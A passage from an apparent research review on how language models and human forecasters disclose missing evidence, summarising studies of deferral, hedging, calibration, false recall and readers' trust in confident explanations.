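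One sentence is unlikely to have given Claude a new ability to recognise gaps, so it probably didn't mention most of them because of the original prompt, not because it couldn't recognise them. That prompt didn't tell the models to stay within the material, so filling a gap from their own knowledge didn't necessarily break the instructions, and some of the "unsupported" claims may have been true. If forecasts work the same way, readers can't infer from a missing caveat that the evidence was complete, or even that the model failed to notice a gap, unless the prompt requested caveats.

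The pilot measured unsupported claims, not disclosures. A reply that skipped an uncovered part without mentioning it counted as correct, so the zero for Claude doesn't mean it disclosed every gap. The cases also came from one author, whose judgements matched the main AI judge's on only 20 of 30 parts in the last check.

Even with the instruction, models sometimes removed a qualification that was in the material, turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". The stricter judge found added claims of this general kind in 17% of Claude's covered parts and 19% of Llama's. A model that does this when forecasting could omit a pollster's warning about a small sample.

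*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models showed a similar dependence on instructions. The researchers wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado, using the state's laws and training materials. They left one to four facts needed for a decision out of 56% of the questions, so the right answer to those was "inconclusive". Every system received the same legal documents.

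With a standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's NotebookLM deferred in 8% of the incomplete cases, Gemini 3 in 15% and GPT-5.2 in 30%. GPT-5.2 recognised larger gaps more easily, deferring in 70% of cases with four facts missing. With one fact missing, Claude and NotebookLM deferred in only 7% of cases. Claude declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of all incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

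The standard prompt asked for a "clear determination", which may have discouraged the models from deferring. A longer prompt told them to answer "inconclusive" and name the missing facts when critical information was absent.

| Model | Incomplete cases deferred: standard prompt | Incomplete cases deferred: longer prompt | Accuracy on complete cases: standard prompt | Accuracy on complete cases: longer prompt |
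|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 44% | 84% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 | 15% | 65% | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 90% | 85% | 68% |

With the longer prompt, GPT-5.2 became much better at recognising incomplete cases but worse at deciding complete ones. Claude improved on both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. The deferral instruction may not be the only cause of the change, because the longer prompt contained other advice, such as assuming that claimants were available for work.

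Afane and colleagues got the best balance by splitting the task into steps. Their system, SPEC, lists the facts that the law requires, checks each against the case, and reviews the result in a separate step before deciding. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was right on 89% of both complete and incomplete cases.

### Medical questions with information removed

Tests of medical AI have used newer models and less structured questions. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. AI judges assessed whether each reply acknowledged the missing text, asked about it or qualified its advice, or instead gave a confident, definitive answer.

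AI judges from other companies rated Claude Opus 4.8 as giving confident answers in 8% of cases, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%. When GPT-5.5 judged its own replies, its rate was 14%. These rates may be too low. On a sample of 50 replies, the AI judges rated 66% to 84% as handling the missing data appropriately, while two independent clinicians gave figures of 52% and 70%.

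The deletions were crude, however. Afrasyab checked the 33 distinct prompts behind those 50 replies and judged that 14 could still be answered. In addition, 24 of the prompts broke off mid-word, which may have made the omission easier for the models to detect. The study also didn't score replies to the full messages for the same behaviour, so it gives no disclosure ratio, and a model could do well on the test by qualifying everything it says about medicine.

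Afrasyab also altered 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing test. The four models chose a wrong option in 6% to 18% of cases when the right option was replaced by "None of the other answers is correct". They chose a wrong option in 10% to 20% of cases when the patient's description was removed and the options included one for not having enough information. The prompt included a hint that such an option might be right, so these rates are probably lower than they would be without it.

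*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The researchers replaced the right option with a statement that there was insufficient information to determine the correct answer. Five models chose that statement in only 16% to 38% of cases. GPT-5 chose it in 19%, although it had answered 83% of the original questions correctly.

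This is a weak test of whether models notice missing data, because the researchers removed an answer and left the medical details in place. A model that knows the deleted answer has enough information, so the statement marked as correct is false. When Afrasyab used the wording "None of the other answers is correct" on questions from the same collection, four newer models failed 25% to 41% of the time, compared with 62% to 84% here. The wording and the newer models could each explain part of the difference.

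### Gaps that do not exist

Models also report gaps when the information is complete, which lowers the disclosure ratio. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) give the example of a question about how much the band Metallica earned from its 2004 tour. According to the supplied text, the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. In one run, the model said that this was enough to answer the question. In another, it objected that the text didn't separate tour income from other earnings. The researchers had labelled the text sufficient, but the objection is reasonable, so whether a reported gap counts as a false alarm can depend on how explicit the text must be to count as sufficient.

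Such judgements often changed from one run to the next. Jain and Garimella found that the share of questions with conflicting judgements rose sharply from one run to two and levelled off after about four. The presence or absence of a caveat in a single reply is therefore an unstable signal.

Asking a model directly whether it needs more information makes it easier to count both missed gaps and false alarms. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, asked the small model GPT-4.1 nano to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and depression in 45 invented cases, each with three versions of the prompt. The model said it needed more information in all 45 trials with details left out and in 6 of the 36 trials with clear evidence for one diagnosis. If the clear cases needed nothing more, its rate of correct reports was 6 times its rate of false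 alarms.

The next table shows the ratio for the tests where it can be calculated, counting a refusal, a deferral or a request for more information as a disclosure. Only the legal figures for complete cases are upper limits, because Afane and colleagues count needless deferrals and wrong decisions together as errors on those cases.

| Test and setting | Disclosed, information missing | Disclosed, information complete | Ratio |
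|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gu: Qwen3-4B, no instruction | 47.0% | 0.0% | No finite value |
| Li and Gu: Qwen3-4B, with instruction | 74.8% | 0.6% | About 125 |
| Li and Gu: Qwen3-4B, trained on one problem | 86.1% | 3.2% | 27 |
| Nazzal: GPT-4.1 nano, asked directly | 100% | 17% | 6 |
| Afane and colleagues: GPT-5.2, longer prompt | 90% | At most 32% | At least 2.8 |
| Afane and colleagues: SPEC | 89% | At most 11% | At least 8 |

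Qwen3-4B's results show why a reader needs both rates. Training lowered the ratio from about 125 to 27, so each disclosure became weaker evidence of a gap. The ratio of 125 is imprecise because it depends on about two false alarms. But the model missed 14% of gaps after training, compared with 25% when it relied on the instruction, so a lack of disclosure became stronger evidence that no data was missing.

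### Whether the gap changes the number

A model that gives a definite answer despite missing data could still signal the gap by lowering its confidence. In May 2026, van Buuren tested a related measure in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* by gradually removing the passage that GPT-4o mini needed to answer factual questions. The model answered each question ten times, and van Buuren measured confidence as the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The model never stated its confidence as a number.

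The 148 questions that depended on the passage were selected only if the model gave essentially the same right answer every time with the full passage, so accuracy and confidence both started at or very near 1. With the passage removed, accuracy fell to 0.05, but confidence fell only to 0.52.

van Buuren found that a second measure, entropy, followed the loss of information more closely. Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread:

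H = −Σ p_k × log(p_k)

p_k is the share of replies that gave answer k. If five of ten replies agree, confidence is 0.5 whether the other five share a second answer or all differ. Entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second. Entropy's advantage on the 148 questions comes partly from how they were selected, because the selection rule also required high entropy without the passage. The same pattern was weaker in the full sample of 400.

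Neither measure helps if the model repeats the same wrong answer. Without the passage, GPT-4o mini consistently took "AFC" to mean the Asian Football Confederation, when the question referred to the American Football Conference. About 10% of the 400 questions had a consistent error of this kind, with almost no spread in the answers from which a reader could detect it.

Stated confidence falls when information is missing, but not always by the right amount. In Nazzal's trials that had a correct diagnosis, average confidence fell from about 84% when the evidence was clear to 73% when details were missing. When the analysis included the undecidable cases and adjusted for the strength of the remaining evidence, missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 percentage points. A small fall was justified, because accuracy fell only from 100% to 94%. Conflicting evidence caused a worse mismatch between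 confidence and accuracy. In nine trials where moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline competed with signs of depression, the model averaged 73% confidence but was right four times.

GPT-5 lowered its confidence too little when Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct option. Its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, while its share of correct choices fell from 83% to 19%. The researchers also added warnings that clinical details might be missing, which lowered average confidence by at most about four points in any of the five models. But the warnings removed no information and accuracy barely changed, so leaving confidence unchanged was defensible.

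Missing data should also affect how firmly a model holds its forecast, as with the wide and narrow Beta distributions described earlier. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this with predictions of coin tosses. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the chance of heads after k heads in n tosses is:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Five heads in eight tosses give a forecast of 60%, and 40 heads in 64 give 62%. If the next 16 tosses include only four heads, the first forecast should fall to 38%, but the second only to 55%.

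Li and colleagues used such changes to measure how much weight a model's existing estimate carried, counted in new tosses. An estimate based on 64 earlier tosses should count as much as 64 new ones. Across nine open models, it counted as much as 20 to 53 tosses when the model was given the full list of results, and 9 to 151 when it was given only the totals. For the smaller models, a summary counted for a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 or 64. These models could repeat that the evidence consisted of eight cases and still change the forecast as little in response to new evidence as if there were many more. When a model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning, the 64 tosses counted for 58 to 67 in either format.

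### From known answers to forecasts

The coin experiment uses artificial predictions, and the legal, medical, mathematical and reading tests all use questions with known answers. None of them measures how often a model discloses missing data when it forecasts real-world events, and nobody seems to have published a disclosure ratio for such forecasts.

Models that make forecasts probably also fail to report some gaps they notice, because they have had similar training. Instructions probably affect their reporting too, since a prompt that asks only for a probability gives little reason to discuss the evidence. The exact rates don't carry over to forecasting, because they vary too much with the model, the prompt and the size of the gap, and because a forecast always lacks some information.

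For the same reason, refusing to forecast is rarely the best response to missing data. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models to choose between asking for the missing fact, giving a conditional answer and abstaining. In the election example, a conditional answer would be "90% if the party is still ahead in the polls, 40% if it is not". Unlike a generic warning about missing data, this tells the reader what to look up and how much it matters.

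Forecasting models also have gaps in what they learned during training, which may be harder to notice than a missing page in a set of documents. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that GPT-4o had a recall of 0.143 on conflict in Somalia, meaning it flagged about one in seven of the cases it should have. The study points out that users couldn't have learned of this weakness from the developer's documentation.

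A simple statistical model given the same conflict records scored 2.4 times as high as GPT-4o, so the main problem there was that GPT-4o used the evidence badly, not that data were missing. Even a perfectly honest disclosure of data limits would not have revealed this.

More news doesn't reliably help either. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* found that recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave models either the latest news item or the whole sequence. The whole sequence brought no consistent improvement, and often made the larger models tested, such as Qwen-7B and LLaMA-8B, less likely to revise their forecasts in the same direction as human forecasters. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) argues that more news can make forecasts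 less true, and includes a prompt warning models that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. A forecast that discloses a lack of recent news therefore isn't necessarily worse than one based on plenty of it, and it would take separate evidence to show whether disclosures go with larger errors.

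## Whether admitting gaps goes with accurate forecasts

A forecaster's admission that evidence is missing could be a reason to trust the forecast more or to trust it less. Forecasters usually discover a gap by looking for the evidence, so the admission may be a sign of careful work. But missing evidence also leaves the forecaster with less information, so the admission may be a sign that the question is hard.

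Both arguments can be right because they compare the forecast with different alternatives. In the earlier election example, the best forecast is 75% without recent polls and either 90% or 40% with them, depending on what they show. The table shows the expected Brier scores of three forecasters.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Has the polls | 90% or 40% | 0.135 |
| Lacks the polls, says so and adjusts | 75% | 0.188 |
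| Lacks the polls and ignores the gap | 90% | 0.210 |

Although the forecaster who admits the gap handles it perfectly, they can expect a worse score than the one who has the polls. They can expect a better score than the one who ignores the gap, but only because they adjust their forecast to 75%. The argument that admissions reveal careful forecasters therefore holds only if those who report a gap also adjust for it.

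### Opposite patterns within and between models

Over many forecasts, the two arguments can produce opposite patterns. Suppose that two hypothetical models, C and D, answer the same 100 questions.

| Model | Forecasts with a disclosure | Brier score with a disclosure | Brier score without | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.160 |
| D | 10 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.228 |

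Each model's forecasts score worse when it discloses missing data, by 0.10 for C and 0.08 for D. Yet C is the better forecaster, although it discloses missing data six times as often. Even its forecasts with disclosures score slightly better than D's without them. A disclosure is therefore a reason to be warier of a forecast than of others from the same model, but someone choosing between the models should choose C despite its more frequent disclosures.

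Pooling the two models' forecasts understates the pattern within each model. The pooled Brier score is 0.214 with a disclosure and 0.183 without, a difference of only 0.03. If C had disclosed gaps in 95 of its forecasts and kept the same two scores, the pooled scores would change to 0.210 with a disclosure and 0.214 without. Disclosures would then appear to go with slightly better forecasts, although both models still did worse when they made one. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

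A worse score also doesn't prove that the disclosure adds anything to the stated probability. C's scores are about what a calibrated model would get if it forecast 72% whenever it disclosed a gap and 89% otherwise. In that case, readers could tell from the probabilities alone which forecasts were likely to have larger errors, and the disclosures would only explain why. D's disclosures are a stronger warning, because its ten forecasts with disclosures score 0.30, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by forecasting 50% every time. If that held over a longer record, a reader would do better to ignore those forecasts.

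The example shows only that the two patterns can occur together. A model could also disclose more gaps because it has worse search tools or less information, and then the model that discloses more gaps would forecast less accurately.

### Uncertain language in human forecasts

Some evidence suggests that people follow the same pattern as models C and D. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) covers 55,099 forecasts with written justifications by 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The researchers ranked the users by Brier score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions each person chose, and compared the top 500 with the bottom 500. A text classifier labelled each sentence of their justifications as certain or uncertain.

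The top forecasters expressed uncertainty in a significantly larger share of their sentences. The researchers also trained a statistical model to recognise good forecasters from their writing. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" made the model more likely to classify someone as a good forecaster, while "there will be" and "he will" made it less likely.

Zong and colleagues measured the errors in financial analysts' predictions of company earnings, using 16,044 notes by 19 analysts, and compared each error with that analyst's own average. The 4,000 most accurate forecasts by this measure contained a smaller share of uncertain statements than the 4,000 least accurate. This fits the argument that hedging is a sign of a hard question, since an analyst is likely to hedge more about a company with erratic profits.

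The researchers suggested that people are more often right when they sound surer, but that skilled forecasters express more uncertainty overall. The evidence for the two parts of this claim comes from different people making different kinds of forecast. The only check on a single group used the 19 analysts. Those who wrote more uncertain statements had somewhat smaller average errors (rank correlation −0.24). With so few people, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.2, so there may be no relationship. The check also did not account for how hard each analyst's companies were to predict.

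The finding about skilled forecasters has held up only partly. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in two tournaments. Among 485 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, those who used more of these words tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. In the Good Judgment Project, which ran in the same 2011 to 2015 tournament that Friedman and colleagues used for their rounding tests, the correlation was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Training in probability made that project's forecasters more accurate, but trained forecasters used fewer tentative words relative to the length of their rationales.

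Another feature, dialectical complexity, predicted accuracy in both tournaments, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. It is a score for how far a text weighs opposing considerations, and in both tournaments it predicted accuracy better than the length of the rationale did. Weighing evidence on both sides therefore seems to be a more dependable sign of skill than tentative wording, which forecasters can add without thinking.

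### Admissions in 55,000 rationales

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used GPT-4o to score 55,463 rationales from the Good Judgment Project. Each rationale was scored on sixty features, such as the use of statistics or signs of confirmation bias, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). The researchers combined the features into a single quality score, using a regression method that gives no weight to features that add little.

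They measured the accuracy of a single forecast by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of up to eleven earlier forecasts on the same question. They measured a forecaster's accuracy by averaging that person's performance relative to other people over a season. In Study 1, the quality score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters. For older methods of text analysis, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39.

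A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, so the rationale is a weak guide to whether a single forecast will do well. Luck explains part of the difference between the two levels, because it has a large effect on a single outcome and mostly averages out over a season. GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of these old questions, which could have influenced its scoring. But when the researchers applied the same formulas to questions that resolved after the training data ended, the correlations were only slightly lower, at 0.16 and 0.46.

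The quality score was better at identifying weak forecasts than excellent ones, so a poor rationale is a stronger reason to doubt a forecast than an excellent rationale is to trust one. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by quality score. Average accuracy relative to the crowd improved by 0.09 Brier points from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The pattern was similar but less pronounced for forecasters.

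Several of the sixty features resemble hedges or admissions. The researchers expected the first four in the table to go with lower accuracy and the last with higher accuracy.

| Feature | What GPT-4o looked for | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | The forecaster says the forecast is mainly a guess | None | None |
| Wallowing in uncertainty | The forecaster laments that the situation is too complex to forecast accurately | None | 0.011 |
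| Extreme confidence | The forecaster says the event "will" or "will not" happen, or is nearly certain | −0.019 | None |
| Speculative terms | The forecaster speculates with words such as "could" or "might" | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Levels of confidence | The forecaster says how sure each part of the argument is | Too rare to test | Too rare to test |

Extreme confidence had the largest negative weight of any feature in the formula for single forecasts. Forecasters who dwelt on uncertainty more often were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.12, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Calling a forecast a guess made almost no difference once the formula accounted for the other features.

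Admissions may still mark hard questions despite these results, because the measure for single forecasts subtracts the crowd's error on the same question, which removes most of the effect of difficulty. If a forecaster admits to guessing on a hard question and does as badly as everyone else, the measure will show no effect. The result for guessing suggests only that people who admitted it did about as well as others facing the same question.

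The individual weights also need careful interpretation because the features overlap. The feature "inevitable or impossible", which covers claims that an event must or cannot happen, had a positive weight of 0.011 for single forecasts, although such claims resemble extreme confidence. The formula may have separated justified certainty about easy questions from unjustified certainty about hard ones, but the weights alone can't show this.

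The study provides the least evidence on disclosures of data limits. A feature called "levels of confidence" would have captured forecasters pointing out the weakest assumptions in an argument, but the researchers dropped it before the analysis because fewer than 1% of the rationales showed it. They dropped a feature for judging the reliability of sources for the same reason. People in this tournament seldom gave the specific accounts of missing or doubtful evidence that would be most useful to a reader.

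In both formulas, agreement between the forecast and the rationale had the largest positive weight. This feature includes whether the uncertainty expressed in words matches the number, so a forecaster who describes the evidence as thin and then says 95% would score lower on it.

### False memories and admitted gaps

A model can also admit that it does not remember something. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested this by giving 1,300 Polymarket questions that had closed in 2023 or 2024 to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each model for probabilities and, if it remembered the event, the outcome. If it did not remember, they told it to say so and not to invent details. When a model recalled the right outcome, another model with web search checked its supporting facts.

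For each question, the researchers then found the ten past questions most similar to it, leaving out any about the same event. They counted how many of the ten the model had recalled correctly, partly correctly (the right outcome with factual errors), wrongly or not at all. Finally, they compared models on the same question to see how these counts related to forecast error.

| Model's recall of similar past events | Difference in Brier score from partly correct recall | Standard error |
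|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | 0.200 | 0.055 |
| No memory, as the model admitted | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| Fully correct | 0.015 | 0.030 |

Each difference applies if all ten similar events move from partly correct recall to the category shown. If only one of the ten moved, the Brier score would rise by 0.020 if the model remembered that event wrongly and by 0.007 if it admitted having no memory of it. Bhaskara and colleagues call the wrong memories "confidently wrong", although the models gave less extreme probabilities for these events than for those they recalled correctly.

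If a model has no accurate memory of similar events, its forecasts tend to be better when it admits this than when it misremembers. But the results don't show that such an admission is a sign of a good forecast, because forecasts were still worse when the model admitted having no memory than when its memory was partly correct.

A reader also can't tell which claimed memories are false, so the useful comparison is between admitted gaps and all claimed memories, true or false. When these models claimed to remember an outcome, their average grade was about 0.91, on a scale where a wrong outcome scores 0 and a fully correct memory scores 1, so at most about one claimed memory in ten was wrong. At that rate, the estimates in the table imply that claimed memories go with a Brier score at most 0.03 above the level for partly correct recall, compared with 0.066 for admitted gaps. An admission would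 be a better sign of an accurate forecast only if more than about 28% of claimed memories were false. This threshold is rough because the estimates behind it are imprecise.

Yang and colleagues asked models about past events from Kalshi and found that Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognise events in every category. Almost all their recollections about climate, weather and politics were false. GPT-5, by contrast, was right about every economic and political event it claimed to recall. So what a reader should infer when a model admits a gap depends on how often that model's claims to knowledge are true.

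The recall study is observational, so it can't show that false memories cause bad forecasts. Thin coverage of a subject in a model's training text may cause both. Also, the questions with known results closed in 2023 and 2024, while the models' training data run to late 2024 or early 2025. A model could therefore have recalled the answer to a question that the researchers treated as a forecast.

To avoid this, Bhaskara and colleagues also used questions that were still open. Because these had no outcomes yet, they measured how far each forecast was from the market price. When they compared models on the same question, models that recalled similar events better tended to make forecasts closer to the price. The relationship disappeared when they compared questions within the same subject area and adjusted for how uncertain the market was. Closeness to the market price also doesn't measure accuracy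 directly, even if the market is hard to beat.

It is unclear from the study whether models that admit more gaps forecast more accurately. On the past questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported no memory most often (33%) and had the worst Brier score (0.141), while GPT-5.5 reported it least often (21%) and had the best score (0.082). This reverses the pattern for models C and D. However, GPT-5.5 gave no usable probability for about 14% of the questions. Counting those as gaps would raise its rate to about 32%, level with the two Claude models, and the pattern would largely disappear. A model that remembers more also has a direct advantage on questions about the past, which it would not have on questions about the future.

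Finally, the admissions in this study were about similar past events, and the models made them only because they were prompted to. A user would not find them in a forecast.

### The test that is still missing

No published study appears to have tested whether models' unprompted disclosures predict the accuracy of their forecasts. The closest evidence comes from questions with known answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones without being asked. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. This supports the argument that hedges mark hard questions, but the signal was weak (AUROC 0.56) because the models stated most of their wrong answers without a hedge.

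Disclosures were even rarer. Some questions left out information the model needed, such as which person or place the user meant. Models answered 471 of these anyway, and they stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first in only 27 cases (5.7%). The researchers found these cases by text matching, which may have missed some. Hedging didn't make up for the lack of disclosure, since models hedged wrong answers to incomplete questions only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%), a difference that could be due to chance.

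*SELFDOUBT* (2026) looked for hedges in the written reasoning of seven models. When the reasoning contained none, the answer was right 96.1% of the time. But the share of reasoning without hedges ranged from 0.9% for Gemini to 53.3% for Claude. Part of this variation comes from how much of the reasoning each company reveals, because summaries contain fewer hedges than full transcripts. A lack of hedges can therefore suggest that a given model's answer is right, but differences in how often two models hedge may mostly reflect how their reasoning is presented.

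Some forecasting tests include parts of the missing study on whether admitting gaps goes with accurate forecasts. Yang and colleagues had an AI judge rate how well rationales recognised uncertainty, but the ratings don't record whether a model disclosed missing data. *WorldReasoner* (2026) uses small samples to compare the quality of reasoning and sources behind right and wrong forecasts, but doesn't examine disclosures.

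*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) may be the most suitable starting point. It collected forecasts from seven models for all 104 matches of the 2026 men's football World Cup before each match. Each forecast includes probabilities and a short rationale, and the data are public. The researchers sorted 1,456 rationales by topic without seeing the results, but they had no category for missing data, so adding one would be an easy first step.

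A full study would need several models to forecast the same unresolved events, with a prompt that asks for a probability and a rationale but doesn't mention caveats. People who don't know the outcomes or which model wrote each rationale would mark every specific disclosure of missing evidence and keep it separate from general hedging. The researchers could then estimate the patterns within and between models together:

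squared error = a + W × (d − d̄) + B × d̄ + noise

Here d is 1 if the forecast includes a disclosure and 0 otherwise, and d̄ is the share of that model's forecasts that include one. W measures how much larger a model's errors are when it discloses a gap. B measures how average error changes from models that never disclose to models that always do. For models C and D, W is 0.095 and B is −0.136.

Researchers should estimate W in more than one way. The unadjusted estimate shows whether a reader should expect a larger error after a disclosure. Adjusting for the stated probability shows whether the disclosure adds information beyond that probability. Adjusting for the question shows whether the model did worse than others did on the same question.

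The study would also have to be large. If a calibrated model's probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and it discloses gaps in 30% of its forecasts, about 580 independent forecasts would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in Brier score. If it discloses gaps in only 6%, about 2,200 would be needed. One World Cup has far too few matches, but Schröder and colleagues are extending their test to league football, which has dozens a week. Estimating B requires many models as well as many forecasts. With 20 models, the correlation between disclosure rate and accuracy would have to exceed about 0.44 to be distinguishable from zero.

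LLM-SoccerArena also has models forecast the same matches with and without web search. Access to search improved the average Brier score by 0.023. A model without search can't see current news about injuries or team selection, so researchers know this information is missing whether or not the model mentions it. They could compare only the forecasts made without search, to see whether errors are smaller when the model mentions the missing news. Since all of these forecasts lack the news, its absence wouldn't explain a difference in their errors.

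## How non-expert readers judge confident analysis

Nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known, and a reader without expertise can't easily judge the argument behind it. Someone reading a model's forecast of an interest rate decision may not know which inflation figures the central bank watches, or whether the forecast leaves out an important speech. But anyone can notice how confident the analysis sounds, how long and detailed it is, and how precise its numbers are.

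Length and confidence are of some use as cues when a person wrote the analysis. A colleague who has written three pages has probably spent an afternoon on the question, and will be embarrassed if a firm prediction fails. A language model can write three pages in seconds, whether or not it has found anything relevant. Readers who judge it as they would a colleague may therefore give length and confidence too much weight. Researchers have tested both cues, but apparently not the effect of decimal places on lay readers, so it is only a guess that false precision impresses them in the same way.

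### Long rationales and accurate forecasts

Some of the best data on how people judge written forecasts come from Study 3 of Karvetski and colleagues' analysis, which used GPT-4o to score human-written rationales from the Good Judgment Project. In the tournament's final season, forecasters on a second platform read selected rationales as "tips" and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. They had already forecast the same questions and didn't see the probability that went with each rationale. Study 3 covers 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales.

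| Measure | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with the forecast's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of word count | 0.62 | −0.03 |
| Average human rating | – | 0.07 |
| Automated quality score | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The square root of a rationale's word count, which gives each extra word less weight in a longer rationale, alone accounts for about 38% of the variation in ratings. The ratings account for about 0.5% of the variation in accuracy. They did help to identify the worst forecasts, since accuracy improved as ratings rose among the lowest-rated third of forecasts, but not among the other two thirds.

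The raters preferred concrete, factual rationales and marked down gut feeling and one-sided use of evidence, which generally matched what predicted accuracy. But they misjudged how much each feature mattered. When Karvetski and colleagues predicted both ratings and accuracy from the same list of features, length had the largest weight for ratings but a slightly negative one for accuracy. Extreme confidence was again the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast, yet it had almost no effect on ratings.

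Longer rationales may have received higher ratings partly because raters were instructed to reward the use of a training checklist, and a longer text can cover more of its items, such as comparison classes, key players and unlikely events. The raters were also tournament forecasters, not lay readers. Even so, pairs of raters who scored the same rationales agreed only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.33.

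People judged rationales better in Study 4 than in Study 3. Study 4 used a newer experiment with 42,809 rationales for questions that resolved in summer 2025, and participants rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, slightly higher than the automated score's 0.16. Asking readers whether a text should change their minds may work better than asking whether it follows good practice, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

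Length is also a better guide to a forecaster's accuracy than to the accuracy of a single forecast. In a separate comparison across tournament seasons, word count had an average correlation of 0.03 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.30 with the accuracy of forecasters. The second figure partly reflects diligence, because the accuracy measure gave credit for answering more questions. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous season was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.70. Even the modest correlation with length may not hold for AI models, because the length of a model's answer depends heavily on its settings and on what the user asked for.

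### How readers judge a model's answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how the length and tone of model-written explanations affect readers' confidence in a model's answers (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). Each of the 301 participants saw 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all well behind current ones.

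In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models produced by default. Their estimates had an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

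Readers also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. Some of that error comes from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 55% of them right. Readers who expected more typical accuracy would have overestimated the models even if the tone of the answers had not misled them.

The second experiment separated tone from length. The models wrote explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some were long (typically 64 to 115 words), some were short (24 to 34 words), and some gave just the statement of confidence and the answer. The 179 participants gave higher probabilities when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 for long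 explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings for which the two happened to match, so the result is a simulation, not a separate trial. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not become more accurate. Participants had agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model.

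Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one, but someone using a forecast can often respond to doubt by waiting or not acting. Better wording might therefore help forecast users more than it helped these participants, although nobody seems to have tested this.

Tone also affects readers differently across languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and gave each person 30 hard geography questions in that language and 30 in English. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer.

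| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants relied on a firmly worded reply | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's firmly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Both rates multiplied | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak, but the same people who took a hedge as a warning in English were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese. A developer who tested hedges only in English would overestimate how cautious they make people reading in Japanese. In French and German, people responded to hedges much as they did in English.

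The last row of the table is a rough indicator of risk. It combines people's reliance on geography answers with the model's errors on a different set of exam questions, and it assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one.

### Why random hedges improved accuracy

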